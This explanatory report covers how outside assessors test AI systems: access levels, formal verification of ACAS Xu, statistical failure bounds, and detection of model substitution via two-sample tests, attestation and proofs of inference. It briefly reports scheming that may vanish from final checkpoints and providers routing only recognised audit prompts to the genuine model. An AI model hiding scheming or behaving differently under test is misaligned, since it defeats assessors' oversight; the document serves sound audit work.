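# Checking AI policies from the outside: testing and verification without access to training

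## What the assessor receives and what is withheld

External assessors examine AI systems that they did not build. They include auditors, aviation certifiers, government testers and research groups invited by a developer. Most start work after the developer has gathered the data, trained the system and picked a final version. They have to judge the system's safety using a copy of that version, or only a connection through which they can use it.

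### A small policy and a large one

The assessor examines a policy, a trained system that maps observations to actions or outputs. Policies vary greatly in size and function.

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, sits at the small end. Its input is seven quantities: the distance to another aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's bearing and heading, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. Its output is one of five advisories, either "clear of conflict" or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Engineers first worked out the choices by dynamic programming, a method that computes the best action in each state from the value of the states that can follow. They stored the results in a table with a score $Q(s,a)$ for every advisory $a$ in each of 120 million states $s$. The policy was to look up the advisory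 with the best score:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a Q(s,a)$$

The table took up more than 2 gigabytes, which was too big for certified avionics. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained a neural network to reproduce the scores in a thousandth of the space. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, examined a version that splits the work among 45 networks. Each has 300 ReLU nodes, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Together the networks take up less than 3 megabytes.

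A language-model agent is a policy too. Its input is text, such as the user's request, standing instructions and documents. Its output is also text, and a surrounding program treats some of it as commands, for example to run code or search the web. The results go back in as new input and the cycle repeats, sometimes for hours. Nobody can describe the possible inputs as ranges of seven numbers. The program also usually picks each word at random, using probabilities the model computes, so the same request can succeed on one run and fail on the next.

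### Training internals and model internals

Training internals are the data, code, rewards and logs from the policy's training, along with intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved earlier in training. Model internals are the finished policy's weights (the numbers that training adjusted), activations (the values inside the network while it processes an input) and gradients (how much an output would shift after a small change to an input or a weight). A developer can give an assessor all of the model internals without giving them any of the training internals.

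The collision-avoidance network shows how much an assessor can miss when given only the weights. Julian and colleagues first trained it with mean squared error, the usual penalty for a wrong number, and its scores were accurate. But in many states the best and second-best advisories have almost equal scores, so a small error swaps their order, and the network reproduced the table's turning advisories only 72–74% of the time. They switched to a lopsided penalty, which is heavier when the network scores the best advisory too low or any other advisory too high, and agreement rose to 90–94%. The finished weights contain no record of this choice. An assessor with the weights alone could compute the advice for any encounter, but could not tell that the network was meant to copy a table, let alone where the copy is wrong.

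Katz and colleagues were better placed, because two of them, Julian and Kochenderfer, had also worked on the networks. When their method found an input on which one network broke an expected rule, they could compare the network's output with the original table. The comparison confirmed a discrepancy that simulations had also shown, and they flagged it to be corrected by retraining.

For a leading language model, the list of training internals is longer. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) includes the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning (training by reward), the recorded attempts at them, the reward signals, and the developer's responses to warning signs. Apollo tests models for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend. It argues that scheming might be visible in an intermediate checkpoint but no longer visible in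 the final one. A developer who notices troubling reasoning may also add some better-looking examples and continue training, and after enough rounds the final model shows no sign of the problem, for reasons that no outsider can reconstruct. Apollo says it is very uncertain whether detection is easier during training, and it plans to carry out such inspections itself. Its argument is a reason to inspect training runs, not evidence of hidden scheming in any particular model.

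### Kinds of access

The terms for degrees of access come from software and security testing. With black-box access, the assessor can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as output probabilities or selected activations. White-box access gives full use of the model's internals, including the ability to compute gradients and to fine-tune the model (train it further on new examples).

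Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, add a fourth kind, "outside-the-box" access, which is information about development and deployment, such as documentation, source code, training data and the developer's own test results. It is independent of the other three. An assessor can have many documents but only a chat window to the model, or the complete weights and no documents.

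Real arrangements often mix types of access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access to their most capable internal models and the raw chains of thought, the text a model writes before its answer. This falls somewhere between black-box and grey-box access. Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto" white-box access, in which the assessor can run any computation on the model but cannot copy its weights. This allows nearly every test that having the weights would. Evaluators of frontier models also have a graded scale of access, from AL1 to AL3.

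Authors also define the types of access differently. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) includes source code and the training procedure in white-box access, but typically not the training data. The narrower definition above excludes all three. A list of the items an auditor received is therefore much more informative than a label such as "white-box".

The same paper argues for black-box access as the minimum for any audit, partly because the same tests keep working after a developer changes the model's architecture. It also holds that the results reflect how the system would behave in practice. That is true only if the assessor is testing the system that customers will get, and if that system behaves the same way under test. Casper and colleagues consider black-box access insufficient for rigorous audits.

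What an assessor can do with each kind of access depends on the method:

- Sampling means drawing inputs from a test distribution, the population of inputs chosen for the trials, and counting failures.
- Falsification is a directed search for one input or episode that breaks the claim.
- Importance sampling draws dangerous inputs more often than they really occur, then reduces the weight of each result to compensate.
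- Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that a model has but does not normally display.
- Formal verification is a mathematical proof, computed from the weights, that a property holds for every input in a defined set.

| Method | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box | What development information adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Yes | Yes | Yes | A more realistic choice of inputs |
| Falsification | Yes, by trial and error | Yes, with output probabilities as a guide | Yes, with gradients as a guide | Clues about where to search |
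| Importance sampling | Yes, if the assessor controls the inputs and knows how likely each one is | Also possible over the policy's own random outputs | Gradients can help to choose which inputs to favour | Records of how often inputs occur in use |
| Fine-tuning | No | No | Yes | Working code and settings |
| Formal verification | No | No | Yes, if the network is small enough and the property exact | The intended behaviour, as something to check against |

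Fine-tuning normally requires access to a model's weights, but some developers offer it as a service, as OpenAI did for GPT-3.5, which lets customers retrain a model without seeing its weights.

### Statistical statements and proofs

Every assessment starts from a claim that specifies a property, the inputs it covers, and sometimes a tolerated failure rate. Sampling can show that the failure rate is probably below a given number for inputs like those tested, while formal verification can prove that no input in a given set causes a failure.

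Earlier certification work on collision avoidance used 1.5 million simulated encounters. If these were independent random draws and none ended in a failure, the assessor could calculate an upper confidence bound, which is the highest failure rate still compatible with the results at a stated confidence. At 95% confidence, the bound would be about two failures per million encounters, because at any higher rate, 1.5 million encounters without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time. The bound applies to the deployment distribution (the inputs the policy meets in real use) only as far as it matches the test distribution. The policy could still fail at a rate below the bound, and the bound doesn't identify which inputs might cause failures.

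Katz and colleagues considered such testing insufficient to prove that a network has no faults, because the network produces an output at every point of a continuous space and tests can cover only some of those points. Their program, Reluplex, works from the network's weights instead. It searches for an input that satisfies both the network's arithmetic and the opposite of the desired property. Any such input is a counterexample, and if the program can establish that none exists, the property holds for the whole set of inputs searched. They used it to prove that, for defined sets of encounters with the intruder directly ahead, none of the 42 networks tested ever advises "clear of conflict". Another search, on whether one network ever advises a strong turn when vertical separation is large, ran out of time without a result.

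Such a proof fails if any input in the set violates the property, however rarely that input would occur, so the assessor needs no test distribution. The proof's usefulness depends on choosing the right property and the right set of inputs. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, point out that most verification work on these networks concerns single outputs, whereas a collision results from a series of them, with both aircraft moving in between. They analysed whole encounters and found the early prototype unsafe, even when they assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeys at once and an intruder that flies straight. This does not contradict the earlier proofs, which did not cover whole encounters.

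The verification program also needs to be checked for soundness, which means that it never declares a false property proved. Reluplex used ordinary rounded arithmetic, and Katz and colleagues left stronger soundness guarantees for later work.

Sampling can be applied to language-model agents fairly directly, but proof is much harder to apply. The property "advises a strong right turn" is a comparison between five numbers, but it is far from clear what formula would express "does not mislead the user". An assessor without the weights cannot attempt this kind of proof, and Casper and colleagues note that a finite number of queries cannot in general guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions.

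### Why developers withhold access and why outsiders check

The main worry about giving assessors a model's weights is theft. Anyone who copies the file can run the model outside the developer's control, and Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety measures. The remedy is to keep the weights on the developer's machines and have the assessor work there, either remotely or in a secure room.

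Training internals are trade secrets, which are harder to protect. Apollo Research distinguishes secrets that are valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from secrets that fit into a few sentences, such as the details of an algorithm. Limiting how much data can leave the developer's computers protects the bulk data well enough. It doesn't protect the algorithm, because an assessor who has learned the details will remember them, so the developer has to rely on a confidentiality agreement.

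Secrecy also limits what assessors can share. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR on points that METR could check.

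Outside testing also takes up the developer's staff time, because getting a model to perform near its limits requires skills found mostly inside AI companies. Casper and colleagues quote Anthropic's reflection, after an early audit by METR, that closer collaboration would have made the evaluation more effective. Testing the final version of a model also delays its release, which Apollo Research regards as the biggest practical objection to such tests. Some motives for limiting access are less respectable. An audit can expose weak performance or careless risk management, which can damage the developer's reputation and possibly lead to legal liability.

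The main argument for letting outsiders in anyway is credibility. Much of the evidence for a developer's safety claims is confidential, so the public cannot check it, but an independent assessor can read it in private and report a conclusion. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives this as the company's reason, explaining that some of the relevant information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Apollo Research adds that developers have little commercial incentive to look for faults that do not show in the product.

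Outsiders can also bring methods and capacity that a developer lacks. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, points out that an assessor can test whether a safety conclusion still holds under a different method. OpenAI supplemented its own assessments of GPT-5 with outside ones, which covered areas including scheming, laboratory planning and offensive cybersecurity. All of these organisations build or assess models, so none is disinterested, but the point about credibility does not depend on who makes it.

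Outside assessors' access is changing quickly. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), external evaluators until recently often tested the final checkpoint, shortly before public release. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. A month later, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would work inside OpenAI for four months, under agreed limits on access, and examine models both during and after training.

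## Stating the claim and fixing which model is under test

Whatever access the assessor has, they first have to turn a request to check that a system is "safe" into a claim that a test could show to be false. They then have to make sure that the system they test is the one customers will use.

### A claim in five parts

Suppose a retailer plans to let a language-model agent answer customers in a chat window. The agent can look up orders and issue refunds by itself, and the retailer worries that it will pay out money it should not. The claim for the audit is that, with 95% confidence, the agent makes an unauthorised refund in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations with the shop's customers. This claim has five parts:

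- The property defines a failure, here a refund that breaks the retailer's written policy and that no employee approved.
- The unit of trial is the thing the assessor counts, here a whole conversation.
- The input population is the set of situations the claim covers and how often each occurs, here the shop's normal mix of customers.
- The tolerated rate is 1 in 10,000.
- The confidence is 95%. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000 or higher, the audit would wrongly pass the agent at most 5% of the time.

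Changing any of these, such as the property, changes the work needed to test the claim. If a failure means paying a refund that the policy does not allow, a program can find every case by comparing the payments log with the order records. If it also includes promising such a refund, a person or another model has to read the conversations, and the grader's mistakes affect the count. The retailer should also want a second claim about customers who are owed a refund, because an agent that never pays anybody satisfies the first claim.

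The failure rate depends on whether the unit is a single reply or a whole conversation. Single replies are easier to test, but if a conversation has ten replies and each has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of failure, about 1 in 1,000 conversations goes wrong, which is ten times the tolerated rate. In practice, replies in the same conversation are not independent. A customer can use nine messages to build up a story about a lost parcel, and a test of isolated messages would miss a failure on the tenth that depends on that story. This dependence also means that 30,000 replies from 3,000 conversations are not 30,000 independent trials.

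The input population is probably the part of the claim that causes the most trouble. Suppose 1 conversation in 100 comes from someone after money they are not owed, and the agent gives in to 1 in 200 of these people and never fails otherwise. Its overall failure rate is 1 in 20,000, so the claim holds, although the rate among dishonest customers is 50 times the tolerated rate of 1 in 10,000. If word spreads and dishonest customers grow to a tenth of the traffic, the overall rate rises to 1 in 2,000 and the claim becomes false, even though the agent has not changed. An assessor who draws test conversations from last year's chat logs is testing the agent on last year's mix of customers, who were mostly talking to human staff.

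The tolerated failure rate and the confidence level determine how many conversations the test needs. If none of them ends in a failure, about 30,000 independent conversations are enough to support the refund claim. A tolerated rate of 1 in 1,000 would need only about 3,000, while 99% confidence at the original rate would need about 46,000. No number of conversations is enough for a tolerated rate of zero. The rate also has to make sense for the business. An agent with 50,000 conversations a month could make almost five unauthorised refunds a month and still meet the claim, which is acceptable for refunds of $20 but less so for refunds of $20,000. A retailer who cares about the size of the refunds should write the amount into the property.

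### Average-case and worst-case claims

The refund claim is an average over customers. Let $F(x)$ be the chance that the agent makes an unauthorised refund when a customer behaves in way $x$. With $D$ as the input population, the claim is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[F(x)] < 10^{-4}$$

A worst-case claim removes the averaging and requires the same of every behaviour in some set $X$:

$$F(x) < 10^{-4} \quad \text{for every } x \in X$$

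An agent can satisfy the average-case claim while badly failing the worst-case one. For example, suppose a certain paragraph of text gets a refund out of the agent half the time, but only one customer in 100,000 knows about it. It adds just 1 in 200,000 to the average rate, and a sample of 30,000 conversations would most likely miss it. Yet its success rate is 5,000 times the worst-case limit of 1 in 10,000. Weaker tricks can also work for a customer who keeps trying. One that works 1 time in 200 has about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 conversations.

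Sampling suits the average-case claim. Checking the worst-case claim requires either falsification, which can disprove it but not prove it, or formal verification, which is hard to apply to a language-model agent.

The retailer can also move the rule out of the model. If the refund tool rejects any payment without a matching order, above the purchase price or after the return deadline, no message can get such a payment through, whatever the model writes. The assessor can check this in a short piece of ordinary code. This works only for rules that code can express. The model must still judge whether a parcel really was damaged, and the statistical claim must still cover those judgments.

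### What can change behind an interface

A well-stated claim is not useful if it is about the wrong system, and an assessor who works through an interface sees only text. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists the ways a provider could replace the advertised model. It could use a smaller model from the same family, a model from another family, a fine-tuned variant, or a quantised copy, whose weights are stored with fewer digits to save memory and computing. It could also mix genuine and substitute replies. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) adds changes that don't alter the weights, such as a shorter reasoning budget, a truncated context or a cached answer to an earlier request.

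Such changes need not be dishonest. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) checked 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model) every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with openly published weights, where users might expect the most stability. No provider confirmed any of them. Two said they could not share details, and one added that it makes changes regularly. The method detects shifts in output but cannot tell whether a new model, new hardware or new software caused them.

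The instructions and filters around a model can change too. Chauvin and colleagues recount that a modified system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's text) reached users of the chatbot Grok on X three times in 2025. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed two incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update. Similarly, adding one sentence to the system prompt of the retailer's agent, such as an instruction to keep unhappy customers at any cost, could change the refund rate more than a new model would.

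Assessors sometimes get a special test version of a model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, recommend "helpful-only" versions, which do not refuse requests, and access with the safety filters off, because filters can hide how much a model is able to do. Such a setup is right for testing a claim about capability but wrong for the refund claim, which is about the agent with its filters, prompt and refund tool in place. Charnock and colleagues also want evaluators to keep access to the same model after an update replaces it, so that others can repeat the tests.

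The assessor should write down the whole configuration: weights, numerical precision, system prompt, tools and their permissions, filters, and sampling settings. Several checks can then link the tested system to the deployed one.

| Check | What the assessor needs | What the provider has to do | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sample test | Replies from the service and from a reference copy | Nothing | The two behave alike on the prompts sent |
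| Tracking of output probabilities | Regular queries to the service | Return the probabilities | The model's outputs have not shifted since tracking began |
| Commitment to the weights | The published fingerprint, plus the weights or a proof | Publish the fingerprint | The provider cannot later pass off other weights as these |
| Hardware attestation | A signed report and the values it should contain | Use suitable hardware and release the report | The machine started with the expected software |
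| Proof of inference | The proof, the request, the reply and the fingerprint | Compute a proof for each reply | The committed weights can produce this reply |

### Comparing outputs

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the problem as a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of samples could have come from the same source. The assessor sends the same prompts to the service and to a reference copy of the model, with the same settings. For any two replies to a prompt, a similarity score $k$ counts the positions at which they have the same token (a word or a piece of one). If service and reference are the same model, a reply from one should match a reply from the other about as often as two replies from the same source match each other. The test measures the shortfall:

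$$\mathbb{E}[k(y_P,y_P')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y_Q,y_Q')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y_P,y_Q)]$$

Here $y_P$ and $y_P'$ are replies from the reference, and $y_Q$ and $y_Q'$ are replies from the service. To find out how large this number gets by chance, the assessor can repeatedly shuffle the replies between the two sets and recompute it each time.

The test's median power, meaning the share of altered models it detects, was 77.4% with 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each. Gao and colleagues then applied it to 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models in summer 2024, at less than a dollar per audit. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published, some of them by more than a completely different model would have.

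In a harder test, on quantised versions of smaller models, Cai and colleagues found that the method's statistical power stayed below 20%. Classifiers trained to tell a quantised model's text from the original's did no better than guessing. Asking a model what it is reveals its family name at best, and a line in the system prompt can make it give a different one. Cai and colleagues also point out that a provider could recognise audit prompts and send only those to the genuine model, so an assessor should use prompts that look like normal traffic.

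Substitution is also hard to detect because honest providers run the same model differently. They choose their own settings for random word choice, penalise repetition, and add default system prompts, usually without documenting any of it. *API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) recalibrated Gao and colleagues' test to tolerate these differences and found that it then had no power to detect a provider that swapped the model in 10% of 200 requests. The paper's own method runs the claimed model over each reply and measures how improbable the reply is under that model. It fits one randomness setting to the whole batch, which absorbs most honest differences, and counts the replies that are still far too improbable. For under 16 cents in charges, this detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute model and request type. In one combination, where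 the substitute was the previous release of the same model, it detected nothing even with 400 requests.

These tests need a reference to compare the service against. For an open-weight model, the assessor can run the published weights. For a closed model, the best reference is the version the assessor tested, provided the developer keeps it available. Otherwise the assessor can only compare the service with its own earlier outputs. Chauvin and colleagues do this by sending the single letter "x" and recording the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. In laboratory trials, this detected changes as small as one step of fine-tuning. A year of hourly checks costs about 14 cents, against $146 for Gao and colleagues' test. But only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, return the probabilities. For the others, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*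 (2026) offers a method that needs only the output text and costs a thirtieth as much as the next best text-only method.

### Commitments and attested hardware

If the provider cooperates, the assessor can go beyond statistics and use a cryptographic commitment, which is a short fingerprint of a large file. Nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same fingerprint, and if the provider mixes in some random digits, the fingerprint reveals nothing about the weights. An assessor with white-box access can compute the fingerprint of the weights under test and put it in the report. This establishes which file the finding is about, but not that the public service runs that file.

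Hardware attestation can show a remote party which model a machine is running. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that the machine's owner can neither read nor alter. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works on current equipment. At launch, the hardware measures the software it loads and signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The remote party checks the signature and compares the measurement with the expected value. This identifies the model only if the measurement covers the weights or the measured software checks them as it loads them.

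In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025) found that this protection reduced throughput by only 4–8% on NVIDIA's H100 processors, and the loss shrank as the workload grew. However, everyone has to trust the chip maker, and researchers have long known of side-channel attacks, which infer protected data from signs such as timing. *From Models to Services* (2026) adds that a customer can neither switch the protection on nor check the signature unless the provider allows it, which may be the bigger obstacle in practice.

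*Attestable Audits* (2025) applies the idea to audits. The model, test code and test data go into the sealed area. The hardware signs the benchmark results, and a public registry lists them so that users can later confirm they are talking to the audited model. The prototype ran standard benchmarks on Llama-3.1. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes similar hardware for secure facilities where outsiders could examine a model's internals.

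### Proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the chip maker. It lets a checker confirm that a computation was correct without seeing its private inputs. The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, then writes the model's arithmetic as equations between integers. With each reply, it sends a proof that weights matching the commitment satisfy the equations for that request and reply.

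*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains sumcheck, the main technique that lets a checker verify the work without redoing it. Most of a language model's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, and every entry of a matrix product is a long sum. Sumcheck reduces a claim about a sum of $2^n$ terms to $n$ short rounds, so a sum of about a billion terms takes 30 rounds. In each round the checker sends a random number, and the prover has to answer with a simple polynomial consistent with the claim so far. The checker will almost certainly catch a prover who started from a false total.

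South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, used such proofs to show that fixed private weights reached a stated accuracy or fairness score on a public dataset. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) extended this approach to training. In its system, ZkAudit, the developer publishes hashes of the training data and the weights, proves that training on that data produced those weights, and then proves the result of an audit computation on both. The auditor learns the result and the model's architecture but doesn't see the data or weights. Proving every training step takes a lot of computation, so *zkLLMPoT* (2026) certifies only how well a committed checkpoint does on inputs the auditor picks. Xia and colleagues report that this takes 131 seconds for the covered operations of a 13-billion-parameter model on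 a 512-token input.

Proving has quickly become faster. An earlier system, zkLLM, needed 803 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model to process 2,048 tokens. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced FlashProve, which handles the roughly 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick. Song estimates that proving with it takes 71–93 times as long as an ordinary server needs to read in the same text. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, reports 92.5 seconds and 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens through a 32-billion-parameter model, with proving taking 41–50 times as long as running the model. At that rate, proofs for 30,000 refund conversations of that length would cost about $1,900 and keep one graphics processor busy for about a month. This is affordable for an audit, but hardly for every chat a large shop handles. *Beyond Training* (2026), published two months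 before these results, found that none of the four vendors it studied offered such proofs.

An assessor must also check exactly what a proof covers. By default, a FlashProve proof checks a single token, the most likely one to follow a given text, whereas a Sable proof covers the whole reply, including the random choices made in generating it. However, Sable is not zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights, and the refund audit needs more than that, so Sable suits open-weight models.

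Both systems prove that an output came from an integer version of the model, while ordinary services compute with rounded decimals. In Solberg's tests on the 32-billion-parameter model, the integer version and the usual version ranked the same token first at 86.3% of positions. A retailer who wants these proofs has to deploy the integer version, and the assessor has to test that same version.

Song's design leaves the normal service as it is and proves only a random sample of the steps. With the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. That is good enough to catch a provider who saves money by running a cheaper model, but not for the refund agent, where one short command pays out the money. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) also relies on spot checks. The provider commits to a record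 of the computation in 5.8 milliseconds and opens small parts of it on request, while a full zkLLM proof of the same 7-billion-parameter model takes 388 seconds. But the guarantee is weaker than a cryptographic one, because it rests on an assumption about how internal values differ between models.

For the retailer, attested hardware looks like the practical choice for now. It reduces speed by a few per cent instead of by a factor of 40 or more, and it can cover the system prompt and the refund tool as well as the model.

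### What a proof of identity leaves open

A proof links a reply to a set of weights but doesn't show that the reply was right, so an unauthorised refund can come with a valid proof. The proof also covers only what the provider committed to. A filter that is a separate model needs its own commitment, and Song's design, for instance, does not verify that what outside tools return is true. If the order database wrongly lists a parcel as lost, the agent will pay the refund and every identity check will pass.

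Identity checks also reveal ordinary maintenance. When the retailer rewrites the prompt for the Christmas season, the configuration's fingerprint changes, and the old finding no longer covers the system in use. Somebody then has to decide whether the change is small enough to argue that the finding carries over, or whether the 30,000 conversations must be rerun.

Finally, a proof of a test result covers only the data used in the test. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can pass a cryptographically valid audit on a fixed dataset and still do badly on fresh data from the same population. The paper recommends test data that is independent of both the model and its training data. In the refund audit, the retailer should therefore commit to the complete system before the assessor draws the test conversations.

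## Estimating a failure rate from repeated trials

Supporting the refund claim requires about 30,000 conversations without a failure. The short calculation behind this number also underlies most other statistical claims about rare failures.

### Trials without a failure

Suppose a policy fails with probability $p$ on every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that $n$ trials in a row all pass is then $(1-p)^n$. The assessor looks for the failure rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

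$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Solving for $p$ gives the 95% upper confidence bound, $1-0.05^{1/n}$. Solving for $n$ gives the number of clean trials that a claim needs:

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1% takes 299 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956. Since $\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly $-3$, and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small, the upper bound on the failure rate after $n$ trials without a failure is about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A bound ten times lower therefore takes about ten times as many trials.

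As in the refund claim, the 95% confidence level limits how often the test would pass a bad policy. To say that this policy has a 95% chance of having a failure rate below 1%, the assessor would also need to judge how likely different failure rates were before the test.

The policy has to be final before the trials start. *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations*, a 2026 paper on a learned controller that replaces a slower optimising one, fixes the policy and then draws the starting states independently of training and model selection. A developer could instead run ten candidates through 299 trials each and submit one that finished without a failure. If all ten had a true failure rate of 1%, there would be a 40% chance that at least one passed every trial.

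### When some trials fail

If there are $k$ failures, the assessor can use the Clopper–Pearson interval. Its upper end is the rate $p_U$ at which $k$ or fewer failures would have a 2.5% chance, and its lower end is the rate $p_L$ at which $k$ or more would:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p_U^{\,i}(1-p_U)^{n-i}=0.025 \qquad \sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}p_L^{\,i}(1-p_L)^{n-i}=0.025$$

Software usually computes the same two numbers from the beta distribution, as $p_L = B(0.025;\,k,\,n-k+1)$ and $p_U = B(0.975;\,k+1,\,n-k)$, where $B(q;a,b)$ is the value below which a share $q$ of the distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$ lies. With no failures, $p_L$ is zero. Three failures in 1,000 trials give an interval from 0.06% to 0.87%. An assessor who only wants an upper bound can put the whole 5% on that side, which lowers the bound to 0.77%.

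A test plan can therefore allow for a few failures, at a price:

| Failures allowed | Trials to support a rate below 1% | Trials to support a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 29,956 |
| 1 | 473 | about 47,400 |
| 2 | 628 | about 63,000 |
| 3 | 773 | about 77,500 |

The assessor has to pick a row before the test. A zero-failure plan needs the fewest trials, but it often rejects good policies. An agent that fails once in 100,000 conversations, a tenth of the rate the refund claim allows, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 29,956 conversations and being rejected.

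Many textbooks teach a simpler interval, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which is unreliable when failures are rare. If no failures are observed, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval contains only zero. A policy that fails 0.1% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 trials without a failure, so the "95%" interval misses its true failure rate at least that often. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, found that many analysis tools use approximations of this kind and give wrong answers more often than their stated confidence levels allow. They recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval for probabilities.

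That interval works only for pass-or-fail results. For scores between 0 and 1, an assessor can use Hoeffding's inequality, as the controller paper does. This method doesn't require knowing how the scores are distributed, but it needs many episodes. Estimating both of the paper's averages to within one percentage point at 95% confidence takes 18,445 episodes.

### Deciding as the results come in

A plan with a fixed number of trials wastes some of them when the answer is obvious early. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test lets the assessor stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. *Statistical Model Checking* (Legay and Delahaye, 2010) describes how the test works.

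The assessor first names two failure rates to tell apart, say 0.1% (acceptable) and 1% (unacceptable), and accepts a 5% chance of error in each direction. After $m$ trials with $d$ failures, the assessor computes how much better the higher rate explains the results than the lower one:

$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{0.01}{0.001}\right)^{d}\left(\frac{0.99}{0.999}\right)^{m-d}$$

Each failure multiplies $\Lambda$ by 10, and each clean trial shrinks it by about 0.9%. The chance of rejecting a policy that fails 0.1% of the time is $\alpha$, and the chance of accepting one that fails 1% of the time is $\beta$. Under Wald's rule, the assessor accepts the lower rate once $\Lambda$ falls to $\beta/(1-\alpha)$, here 1/19, accepts the higher rate once it reaches $(1-\beta)/\alpha$, here 19, and keeps testing in between.

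If nothing fails, the test accepts the policy after 326 trials, when $\Lambda$ reaches 1/19. One failure delays acceptance by about 254 trials, and two failures within the first 185 trials lead to rejection. For a policy with a 0.1% failure rate, the test takes roughly 400 trials on average. The comparable plan with a fixed number of trials takes 628 and allows two failures.

Wald's thresholds are approximations, so one of the two error rates can slightly exceed its target, but their sum never exceeds the sum of the targets. Legay and Delahaye cite an example with targets of 20% and 10%, where 10,000 simulated tests produced error rates of no more than 17.5% and 8.2%.

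The 326 clean trials support a 95% upper bound of about 0.92% on the failure rate, so it would be a mistake to report them as proof of a rate below 0.1%. The test chooses between two rates, and its error guarantees don't cover the rates in between, which Legay and Delahaye call the indifference region. A policy with a true failure rate of 0.5% would have no failures in the first 326 trials about 20% of the time.

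### Episodes as trials

A failure such as a collision or an unauthorised payment can result from a long series of actions, so statistical model checking treats a whole episode as one trial. The assessor runs the system many times from random starting points, checks each run against an exact property, and applies the same statistics to the passes and failures.

*Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, published in November 2026, gives two typical properties. One is that the policy collides with probability at most 0.01. The other is that, with probability at least 0.99, it reaches its goal without colliding. A robot that never moves could satisfy the first, so the second is usually the better claim. The second also needs a time limit, so that the assessor knows when to count an unfinished episode as a failure. With a limit, 299 episodes, all successful,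 support either claim at 95% confidence. The controller paper likewise gives an unfinished episode the worst possible score on one of its measures rather than dropping it from the sample.

A low collision rate can also hide poor performance. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) reports 10,000 simulated episodes of a neural policy for cooperating agents. Collisions occurred in 0.2% of them, but the agents reached all their targets in only 48.2%. For 20 collisions in 10,000 episodes, the Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 0.12% to 0.31%.

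Legay and Delahaye point out that this method requires only a system the assessor can run, so it suits black-box access and does not get harder as the number of possible states grows. The assessor can also do the runs in parallel. The main restriction is that everything in the environment needs a probability. A refund agent's customers respond to what it writes, so the assessor has to simulate them, and the measured failure rate then depends on both the agent and the simulated customers.

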